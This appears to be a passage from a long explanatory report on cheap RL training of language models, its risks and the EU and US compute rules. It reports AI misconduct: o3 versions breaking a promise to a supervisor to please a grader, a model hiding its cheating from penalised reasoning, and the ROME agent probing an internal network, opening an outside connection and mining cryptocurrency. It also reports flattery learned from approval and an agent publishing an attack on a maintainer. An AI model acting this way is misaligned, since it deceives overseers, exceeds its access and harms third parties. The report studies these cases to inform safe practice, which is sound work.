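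Good behaviour alone therefore can't reveal whether a model is reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, got round this by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain behaviour and the developer prefers the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies show the behaviour is the grader gap:

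$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader wants it}) - \text{rate}(\text{developer wants it})$$

The gap is negative for a model that follows the developer and positive for one that follows the grader. If the documents only made the behaviour more familiar, both rates would rise and the gap would stay the same.

The researchers applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run that had no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it can't finish the task without it. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during the run.

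The documents about finishing the task barely changed the late version's behaviour, since it had broken its promise about as often before it trained on any documents. The documents that said honesty would earn a reward changed its behaviour a lot. So the same model could look honest in a test if it predicted that the test would reward honesty.

The blog post about this work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives a cruder example. A user asks a late version of the model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

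The o3 results come from versions that OpenAI never released, and the increase varied between tests. But the researchers also compared an open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, with a copy trained to cheat by Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On a question of programming style, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the cheating copy. A similar copy of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, and Redwood thought it had learned to cheat less thoroughly. Neither copy came from a small accidental run, so it is unclear whether a few hundred steps of GRPO on a model with 4 billion parameters would have any such effect.

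### Google's misapplied penalty

Experienced teams also apply rewards to the wrong thing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, so the model could lose reward for mentioning a shortcut there, whether or not its answer used one.

To estimate the effect, Google examined a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating cases in which the model didn't mention the cheat rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

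Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Google found the problem because it measured cheating in the solutions separately from what the model wrote about it. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

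A non-expert could make the same mistake by passing a whole rollout to a judge model and asking it to mark down anything that looks like cheating. The judge will then also score any reasoning in the rollout. The user can avoid this by asking the coding agent to send the judge only the final answer and save the reasoning in a log. Unless the agent reports exactly what text the judge received, the user can't easily tell whether it followed that request.

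## Agents that act outside their task: a company's training run and privately run agents

The models in the LeetCode and Countdown runs could tamper only with their own tests. A model that can run commands and reach a network during training can also affect computers unrelated to its task. The best-known case involves a coding agent called ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained it.

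### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

ROME is an open-weight model based on Qwen3. It has 30 billion parameters, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). The team trained it on more than a million recorded attempts at tasks such as repairing software, in which an agent could use tools and run code.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The team first suspected a badly configured network or a break-in. But the violations kept returning at irregular times over several runs, so the team compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular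 attempts in which the agent was running code, and the team found in the logs that the agent had started the steps that led to it.

In one case, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer, which could have given someone at the other end access to the server. The team also found that GPUs meant for training were mining cryptocurrency. None of this was in the agent's instructions or needed for its tasks.

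The training graphs showed no sign of a problem. A user who rents a GPU and watches only the reward would probably notice mining only as slower training, if at all, because a GPU looks just as busy when mining as when training.

The team responded mainly with new training data. It collected and generated examples of security problems, then built a system that hides such problems in ordinary tasks. In one kind of test, the agent could take a shortcut in a programming job by changing protected system files. The team also produced example solutions that avoid the problems, to use in later SFT and RL. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers also tightened the model's restrictions, which the team's own account does not mention. That account also gives no figures for how often the violations occurred before or after the changes.

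### Did RL cause it?

The team calls the behaviour a side effect of using tools "under RL optimization", but its evidence for this is weak. The account appears in a section on collecting training data, which the team did by running several agents with different language models. The agent that misbehaved may therefore have been one of these rather than ROME, although the team's references to RL records point to ROME. The account also doesn't compare the model with an earlier version that had the same access but no RL. If that version had done the same things, RL would not be the explanation.

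The agent may also have let in an attacker by accident. A comment in *sfv's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that it installed a malicious software package. A connection that lets an outsider in is of little use to an agent already working inside Alibaba's cloud, but an attacker could use it to mine cryptocurrency. Trend Micro's *Groups Target Alibaba ECS Instances for Cryptojacking* describes how criminals had already hijacked Alibaba's cloud machines for this purpose.

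The logs, as the team describes them, fit both explanations, because installing a malicious package is also something the agent starts. The team had considered a break-in and could read the full logs, so its conclusion deserves some weight. But its account doesn't include the commands the agent ran, which might settle the question. For a home user, the malicious package is at least as worrying, because the model would have to do nothing stranger than install software without checking it.

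RL can contribute to incidents like this by reinforcing an unwanted action that happens during a successful attempt. Suppose two of four attempts pass their tests, and one of the two also opens an outside connection. In basic GRPO, everything in that attempt gets an advantage of +1, including the connection. If the same action occurs in a failed attempt, it gets −1. Over many groups these effects cancel out, unless the action tends to occur in successful attempts. RL would therefore steadily encourage mining only if attempts with mining scored better than attempts without it, and the team's account doesn't show that they did. ROME's training also used a different method, which gives credit to separate stretches of an attempt.

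RL also gives a model many chances to do something rare, as it did in the LeetCode runs. If an action has probability p in each attempt, the chance that it happens at least once in n attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With an invented rate of one in 100,000, the results are:

| Size of run | Attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The small mathematics run | 800 | 0.8% |
| 200 steps of the LeetCode run | 51,200 | 40% |
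| One million attempts, as for ROME | 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% |

The real rate of such incidents is unknown, and the model in the mathematics run couldn't have mined anything because it had no tools. But the calculation gives a reason to expect fewer incidents in small runs. It also applies without RL, because a company that has agents generate a million examples for SFT gives them just as many chances to act outside their task.

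### Which protections a home user has

ROME's training ran on a system called ROCK, which puts each task in its own sandbox. A separate program controls what each sandbox can reach on the network. The suspicious traffic still reached the cloud firewall, a second layer of protection outside the training system, which detected it. The team doesn't explain how the traffic got that far.

A non-expert would have to find or build most of these protections. Providers differ in what they include with a rented machine, so the table is only a rough guide.

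| Protection | ROME's servers | Rented GPU | Home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sandbox for each attempt | Yes | Only if the training software creates one | Only if the owner sets one up |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Yes | Depends on the provider and settings | Usually few |
| A firewall that alerts someone | Yes | Depends on the provider | Usually not |
| Central logs of what agents did | Yes | Only if the user saves them elsewhere | Only if the agent's software keeps them |
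| People who can investigate | A professional team | The user | The owner |

A home router typically blocks uninvited connections from outside, but it would not normally stop a connection like the one in the ROME case, which started from the inside.

Unlike a home computer, a rented GPU does not hold the user's emails, photographs or saved passwords. A model being trained there can reach only what the user copies over, such as a token for uploading the finished model. But in Hugging Face's tutorial, the coding agent runs on the user's computer and only the training runs elsewhere, so renting a GPU does not limit the agent's access to private files.

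Personal agents have the widest access. The best known is OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to its owner's computer and accounts and requires no RL. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the program breaks a goal into steps, finds and installs the tools it needs, and alerts the owner only when it needs passwords or payment details. *Agents Unleashed* reports that some owners ran up unexpected costs or exposed private credentials in the program's early days.

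One owner in the Scientific American article planned to give the agent a prepaid card with a $100 limit. Owners can limit an agent that runs training in a similar way, by giving it a separate account on the computer, a token that can write to only one project, and a key with a spending limit. Blocking all outgoing connections except the few that the training needs would probably have stopped the connection in the ROME case. A coding agent can help set up these limits, but the owner should make sure the agent can't remove them afterwards.

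Laboratories with far more expertise also had incidents in 2026. OpenAI published an account of one that involved Hugging Face, and the AI safety groups Redwood Research and METR assessed it independently. *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026) lists both documents as background to a podcast episode on how agents cheat in tests.

### Hermes Agent: starting an RL run from a chat

Some personal agents can now run RL for their owners. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, came with RL tools in April 2026. According to Nous Research's *RL Training*, the tools appear once the owner has entered keys for two services: Tinker, which does the training, and Weights & Biases, which records the results. In the standard example, the agent uses GRPO and LoRA to train a separate model, Qwen3-8B, rather than itself.

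The owner first asks the agent to list the available environments. Each one is a short program that supplies problems, turns them into prompts and scores the answers. Once the owner chooses one, such as GSM8K, the agent shows the settings and starts the run. It can then report the average reward, the share of correct answers and the accuracy on a separate evaluation, but only once every 30 minutes. Much can go wrong between reports, since the small mathematics model lost most of its accuracy within 20 steps.

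Nous Research has locked several settings, including the learning rate, the length of answers and the number of steps. This prevents some beginners' mistakes and stops an overconfident agent from adjusting the learning rate when the fault is elsewhere. But the number of steps is locked at 2,500, so someone who wants a short trial has to remember to stop the run.

The reward is not locked, so the agent can help write a new environment, including the function that scores the answers. Before the owner pays for training, Hermes can test an environment on three existing models of different sizes, with 48 attempts each. This should reveal a scoring function that crashes or gives every answer zero, but somebody would have to read the answers next to their scores to notice one that rewards the wrong thing.

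In the GSM8K example, the model in training only writes answers to mathematics problems, so it could not cause what happened on ROME's servers. The personal agent has the keys and can write code on the owner's machine. That access would be just as dangerous if the agent were doing a task unrelated to RL, such as organising the owner's photographs. RL adds a specific risk if the owner's new environment also gives tools to the model being trained.

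### Learning from the owner's replies

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, go further and train the model behind a personal agent while its owner is using it. A judge model provides the reward, so the owner doesn't write a reward function. The judge evaluates each of the agent's actions using what came next, which may be the owner's reply or the result of a command. It rates the action several times as +1 (good), −1 (bad) or 0 (unclear), and the majority rating becomes the reward.

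The judge also looks for corrections that the model can learn from. If the owner writes that the agent should have checked a file first, the judge turns this into a short hint. The system then compares how likely the model was to write each word of its original answer with and without the hint, and trains the model towards the probabilities with the hint. A reply like "thanks, looks good" contains no correction, so it only produces a score.

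Wang and colleagues tested the system on users simulated by a larger Qwen model. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The system counted as successful once the model's first answer suited the user in three sessions in a row. The following figures are averages over five trials, with a separate model for each user. Mem0, the alternative, saves notes about the user and leaves the model unchanged.

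| User | What counted as suitable | Sessions with RL and hints | Sessions with Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | No bold text, numbered lists or boxed answers | 19.2 | 13.4 |
| Teaching assistant | At least 100 tokens | 11.8 | 16.0 |
| Teacher | Warm phrases, such as "well done!" | 14.0 | 15.8 |
| Average | | 15.0 | 15.1 |

For one person with one agent, training was no faster on average than keeping notes. Training did better when all three users shared a model, taking only about ten sessions, but most people don't use a personal agent that way. Notes make every prompt longer, which costs a little more, but the owner can read them and delete a bad one. Nobody can do that with a habit stored in a model's parameters, such as saying "well done!".

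The test also measured style, not the quality of the work. A model could satisfy the teaching assistant with 100 tokens of wrong grading, or the teacher with praise for a failed assignment. The preferences were deliberately simple, and the study wasn't designed to look for flattery, but a real owner's replies could easily reward the same kinds of bad work.

### How approval can teach flattery

Suppose an owner often asks the agent to review business plans. Honest criticism gets a friendly reply half the time and an annoyed one half the time. Praise gets a friendly reply 80% of the time. If friendly replies score +1 and annoyed ones −1, the average rewards are

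$$\text{criticism: } 0.5 - 0.5 = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{praise: } 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$$

Training will favour praise for the owner's plans even if every plan is bad. The owner may discover that a plan was bad months later, when a business fails, but the reward came from the owner's next message. The same problem affects an agent's reports on its own work. If the agent falsely reports that a training run succeeded and the owner thanks it, the false report earns a reward. A non-expert is more likely than an expert to thank the agent for a false report, because non-experts find it harder to check.

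In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT and used by hundreds of millions of people. The update made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. One of the changes was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

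OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Simple arithmetic shows how that can happen. Let the total reward be the main reward plus a times the approval score. If flattery lowers the main reward by 0.2 and raises approval by 0.5, it pays whenever

$$-0.2 + 0.5a > 0, \quad \text{that is, } a > 0.4$$

These numbers are invented, but they show why a reward that is harmless at a low weight can change a model's behaviour once the weight passes some threshold. An owner who trains only on replies has no main reward to offset the reward for approval.

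The case doesn't prove that the ratings alone caused the flattery, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky. But OpenAI said the ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

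OpenAI's pre-release tests mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence that the model behaved well, because it had learned to seek approval. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so many people could notice the problem. The owner of a personal agent gives the approval it is trained on and is also the only person likely to notice the flattery. An owner can keep the original model and regularly give both versions the same few questions, including some bad plans whose faults are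 known. If only the original still points out the faults, the training has gone wrong, even if the new version is pleasant to use.

### An attack by an agent nobody was watching

The most widely discussed incident with a privately run agent happened in February 2026, and the agent's owner is not known to have used RL. The agent, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code, and that the maintainers had reserved this task for beginners who wanted to learn.

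The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh personally. The post came eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity, which Shambaugh considers good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent.

The owner came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The owner had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to write a blog about its work. When the agent mentioned a comment from someone else, the owner usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and left the agent running for six days after it was published.

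Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions or approval, a 20% chance that the owner directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent.

The owner mentions existing models from several companies but no training. Those companies had used RL to develop their models, but the owner shaped the agent's behaviour with a text file. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down when it was right. The agent could edit the file, and the owner didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. An agent's behaviour can therefore change without any change to the model's parameters, although in this case the owner could have read the file.

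The agent's owner had taken some of the precautions a beginner should take, running it on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts. These precautions protected the owner's private data but not Shambaugh, because the agent could use its accounts to publish whatever it wrote. Requiring the owner to approve every public post would probably have prevented an accidental attack, provided the owner read the posts.

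Training on the owner's replies would not have been a substitute for limiting the agent's access. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the owner told it to "act more professional". OpenClaw-RL's judge might well have scored that reply −1 and turned it into a useful hint, which could have made a similar post less likely, but the first post was already public. A limit on access can stop a harmful action the first time. An owner who rarely reads what the agent does would also give it very little useful feedback.

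Shambaugh could see the agent's account and its public activity but not who was running it. The owner had also switched between companies so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents, make their owners liable and allow others to trace them. Such rules would be hardest to enforce against someone who trains an open-weight model and runs it at home, because no AI company would have a record of what the model wrote.

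## What a small compute budget can train and which rules apply

Shambaugh's proposal concerns agents that are already running. Rules for training itself must specify which runs they cover, and both the EU and California rely heavily on the amount of computation to do this. Nearly every experiment described so far used very little computation.

### What different budgets have bought

In mid-October 2026, renting an H100 GPU cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual rentals, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53, so ten hours cost $27 to $35. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, lists one provider's hourly prices for other GPUs, including $3.62 for an H200 and $1.35 for the older A100.

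Three projects from 2025 first drew wide attention to cheap RL on language models. TinyZero trained a small model on the Countdown number puzzle for less than $30. DeepScaleR spent about $4,500 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and raised its score on AIME 2024 from 28.8% to 43.1%. Tina started from the same model, used LoRA and reported about the same score for $9. AIME has only 30 problems, so the scores can't show which method was better. The shared starting model had already been trained on answers written by DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of the time, so much of the training behind both results was done before either project began.

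DeepSeek-R1-Zero is at the other end of the scale. It was a frontier RL run when it appeared in January 2025, and DeepSeek later said it took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $202,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The leading companies rarely publish such figures for their current models.

| Run | GPU time | GPU cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's first tutorial | 20 minutes on a small GPU | $0.30 | A model that nobody tested |
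| One PostTrainBench task | 10 H100-hours | $27–35 | HumanEval from 0% to 37.3% in one case |
| One LeetCode run | 12 H200-hours | About $43 | A model that cheated on 79% of new problems |
| Hugging Face's painting run | 35 H200-hours, plus a second GPU | Over $126 | Better flowers, going by the reward |
| DeepScaleR | 3,800 A100-hours | About $5,100 | AIME 2024 from 28.8% to 43.1% |
| AutoRL's long run | 79,000 GPU-hours | About $217,000 if they were H100s | Software tasks from 52.3% to 63.2% |

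Apart from the first row, the costs use the October 2026 prices. They leave out failed attempts and the coding agent's fees. The results show that a person can clearly change a model's behaviour for less than $50, though not always in the way they wanted. Because the results come from different tests, they don't show how much improvement a dollar buys.

### Why RL needs so few trained parameters

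LoRA is one reason these budgets can be so small. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) found that in RL on mathematics problems, LoRA did as well as training all of a model's parameters, even at rank 1, the smallest correction possible. The first tests used Llama-3.1-8B, partly because Qwen's earlier training on mathematics makes it hard to tell what RL has added. Later tests used Qwen3-8B on harder problems. Thinking Machines sells LoRA training through its Tinker service, so it had a commercial interest in this result. However, mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* describes an independent repeat that also found LoRA could match full training when data was limited.

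The explanation is that RL gives the model very little information. In SFT, every word of an example answer tells the model something. In basic RL, the model writes a whole answer and receives one score. If the score is only right or wrong and the model succeeds with probability p, the most that score can convey, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most 1 bit of information per attempt when the model succeeds half the time, and at most 0.33 bits at the 5.97% success rate from which the ALFWorld agent started. It carries none when the model always fails or always succeeds. A judge's whole-number grade from zero to ten can carry at most about 3.5 bits.

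In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. If each attempt supplies one bit of information about what earned a reward, that comes to about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, more than enough to hold that information. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, so its training supplied at most about 660 kilobytes. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce that run but has not tested this.

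The small mathematics run in which accuracy fell from 23% to 2.5% used 800 answers. Its reward could supply at most one bit per answer, or 100 bytes in total, about as much as a line of text. That is far too little to teach a model mathematics, but it was enough to change which of its existing habits the model used. The 100-byte limit applies to what the model can learn about the reward and does not restrict how much its behaviour can change.

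*TinyLoRA*, from Meta's research lab FAIR, describes a more extreme case in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K after GRPO trained just 13 parameters. Alibaba reported 91.6% for the same model at release, so the training may mostly have brought out what the model could already do with a different prompt or test format.

The one-bit limit applies to methods like GRPO that give a single score at the end. But OpenClaw-RL's hints give the model a separate signal for each word, and SFT can also supply much more information. Thinking Machines estimates that a typical text contains about one bit of new information per token (word fragment). If the 30,000 examples in the last PostTrainBench run described earlier averaged 300 tokens, they contained up to 9 million bits, about 28 times as many as the RL experiment. Someone who wants to teach a small model something new on a small budget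 will therefore do better with a stronger model's answers than with RL.

LoRA falls behind full training when the data contain more information than the added parameters can hold, which kalomaze's *RL Learning with LoRA* associates with some kinds of SFT. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full training, and that LoRA should cover all of the model's layers. Hugging Face's first painting runs met neither condition. A coding agent that copies the learning rate from a script for full training could easily set it too low, and the run would still finish without an error.

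### Why the attempts cost more than the learning

LoRA reduces the cost of learning from an attempt but not the cost of producing it. Consider one table of weights with N rows and N columns. To generate a token, the model uses each weight once, which takes N² multiplications and additions. Full training takes about 3N², because it also has to work out how to change every weight. LoRA of rank R takes

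$$2N^2 + 6NR$$

In the earlier example of a 4,096 by 4,096 table and a rank of 8, LoRA training takes 67% of the compute of full training. Counted this way, generating the attempts takes about a third of the total compute with LoRA.

It usually takes longer, though. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to fetch the weights from memory, so much of its capacity goes unused. During training, the GPU can process every token of a finished answer together. Suppose it works at 5% of its maximum speed while generating and 40% while training. With generation as one unit of work and LoRA training as two, the times are

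$$\frac{1}{0.05} = 20 \qquad\qquad \frac{2}{0.40} = 5$$

Generation then takes 80% of the time. Full training would take 7.5 units of time instead of 5 with LoRA, so LoRA would shorten the whole run by only about 9%. The percentages of maximum speed are invented, and good software can run well above 5% by generating many answers at once. But the example shows how generating attempts can take most of the time even though it involves less arithmetic than training, which fits Hugging Face's warning that generation is often the main bottleneck.

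LoRA's larger benefit is saving memory. Full training typically needs about ten times as many GPUs as running the model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it. A beginner's model may therefore fit on one rented GPU with LoRA but not with full training. Once the model fits, shorter answers and a faster test environment save more money than a cheaper training method.

### Counting operations

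Laws measure a run in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, not in dollars. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to estimate the total C from the number of GPUs N, the time in seconds L, each GPU's maximum speed H and the share of that speed it actually reaches U:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

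The guidelines use 989 trillion operations a second as the maximum for an H100. For one H100 that runs for ten hours at 40%,

$$C = 1 \times 36{,}000 \times 9.89\times10^{14} \times 0.4 \approx 1.4\times10^{19}$$

An RL run would probably do fewer operations. In the example above, the GPU averages only 12% of its maximum speed, which would bring the total down to about 4.3 × 10¹⁸.

### The EU's one-third rule

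The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops one and puts it on the EU market. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another developer's model also becomes a provider. The European Commission treats them as one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most advanced models). As a guide, it checks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

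If the person can't find or estimate the original figure, the Commission uses a third of 10²³, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The table compares these thresholds with a ten-hour run at 40% use and $2.74 an hour.

| Amount of training | Operations | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hours on one H100 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 10 | $27 |
| A third of 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² | 23,400 | $64,000 |
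| A third of the total for a model with 600 million parameters | 4.3 × 10²² | 30,400 | $83,000 |
| A third of 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | $6.4 million |

The lowest threshold is more than 2,300 times the compute used in the ten-hour run. One H100 would take over two and a half years to reach it, and 100 would take about ten days. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* likens renting a large cluster to buying drugs, so availability as well as price may make it hard to go faster.

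The third row uses a model that the Commission gives as an example without naming it. It has as many parameters as the one in Hugging Face's tutorial, and training it on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²³ operations. A larger model trained on the same amount of text has a higher threshold. The Commission defends this by pointing out that the same modification also takes more computation on a larger model, so the rule is equally strict for small and large models.

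The European Commission's guidelines don't mention RL attempts by name, so it is unclear whether all the attempts in a run count towards the total computation. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer throws away. For other models, it counts what contributes directly to changing the parameters. A ten-hour run is far below the threshold either way.

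Someone who did cross the threshold would have to document the modification, publish a summary of the new training data and have a policy on copyright. Releasing the model under a genuinely open licence removes the documentation duty unless the model poses a systemic risk. The duties apply only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which can include supplying one free of charge. The Commission gives uploading a model to a public site as an example of putting it on the market. Hugging Face's skill does this by default, so a small business could publish a model without meaning to.

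The rule was still in place in late 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to these thresholds among the amendments that took effect in July, which postponed several deadlines and added a new ban. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model providers since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests three weeks after these enforcement powers began.

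Staying below the threshold does not guarantee that a developer won't count as a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, but also that the guidelines are not legally binding and that each case needs its own assessment. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, and in principle it could decide that a modification that used little compute had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present and calls the rule primarily forward-looking.

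### Rules that apply whatever the compute

Whether other parts of the AI Act apply depends on what a system does. Under the Commission's draft guidance, as Mayer Brown describes it, a tool that filters and ranks job candidates counts as high-risk if its scores are the main basis for the decision. The rules for such systems apply from 2 December 2027 and would cover such a tool even if its model cost only thirty cents to train.

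The new ban covers AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems released without reasonable measures to prevent such output. The ban has no compute threshold. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

The EU has also adopted something close to the identification rule that Shambaugh wanted. Under guidelines from July 2026, an AI agent that deals with people must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it acts. This might not have helped Shambaugh, because the duty falls on whoever provides the agent, and MJ Rathbun's anonymous owner had combined a free program with models from several companies.

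California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is about seven million times the ten-hour run and would cost roughly $190 million at the same price. The total includes later fine-tuning and RL, but someone counts as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, that much computation themselves, so fine-tuning a very large open model at home would not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is also aimed at large developers of frontier models. Ordinary laws on hacking, fraud, privacy and discrimination still apply to everyone else.

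Contracts can apply to much smaller runs. A company that rents out GPUs or offers RL as a service can ban certain uses and close the account of a customer who breaks its terms, whatever the job cost. The original model may also come with conditions, such as the list of prohibited uses in Meta's Llama licences. A coding agent can download and train such a model in a few minutes, even if the user hasn't read the licence, so it is worth asking the agent to summarise the terms first. The licence still applies on a home computer, although no service provider is monitoring for violations there.

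### The case that small compute means small risk

All of these thresholds are based on the assumption that a run with little compute is unlikely to create much danger. The low information content of RL supports this assumption, as do some results from 2026. The coding agents in PostTrainBench mostly taught small models to give answers in the right format, and Anthropic's reward-seeking model needed far more training than a hobbyist could afford.

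OpenAI tested the assumption before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's own training methods to try to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good RL software, specialised data and a GPU budget of perhaps a million dollars or more. They did not release the resulting models.

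The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The model scored slightly higher on professional-level hacking contests, but the difference was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together, it never succeeded without hints. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches. More training on hacking problems did not fix these weaknesses, probably because the model had already had extensive training as an agent.

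The biology results were less reassuring. Scores rose substantially on several tests, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it scored about the same as OpenAI's o3 and about three to five points higher than an open-weight DeepSeek model that could also search the web. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisers judged the trained models below the company's "High" capability level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat.

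Experts with a million dollars gained little, so a beginner with $30 should gain even less. The study is the best evidence that small runs are safe, but it covers only one model, in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that better data and tools might have achieved more. They compared the model mainly with o3, and far stronger models have since come out. They also didn't test a novice working with a coding agent. They note that assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice would probably have, but coding agents may since have made that work easier.

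An attacker who spent a million dollars on gpt-oss-120b would still be well below the EU's threshold. OpenAI used about 2.1 million H100-hours to train the model, and the threshold is a third of that, which is 700,000 hours, or about $1.9 million at October's price.

### What a cheap run inherits

A ten-hour run on the Commission's 600-million-parameter example would add 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations to the 1.3 × 10²³ already used to train the model, or about 0.01% of the total. The size of the run is therefore almost no guide to what the finished model can do, because nearly all of its ability comes from the earlier training, which someone else did.

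The same training can also achieve more with a better starting model. When Mao and colleagues gave two saved versions of OLMo-2 the same training, the later version improved several times as much as the earlier one. Their experiment involved mathematics, and nobody knows whether dangerous skills follow the same pattern.

Open-weight models have kept improving. In the 2026 TrainExplorer results, Kimi K3 was almost as good as Claude Opus 4.8 at training another model. A person who downloads a model like that gets an ability that once required access to a leading company's system, though running one as large as Kimi K3 takes far more hardware than a single GPU.

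A defender of small runs can argue that the ability was public before the run began, so whoever does the run is responsible only for what it adds, and the developer who released the weights is responsible for the rest. This argument is good for most skills but weaker for safety training, because people can remove a model's refusals with little compute and without making it much less capable. Doing so adds no knowledge but makes the existing knowledge easier to misuse.

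Comparing each model only with those already available can also miss risk that builds up over several releases. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss added little to the risk from other open models, but they warn that a series of such small increases could together reach a dangerous level, and no developer may see a reason to stop. They therefore recommend also assessing the absolute level of risk, and say that even small open models could reach the "High" level if progress continues.

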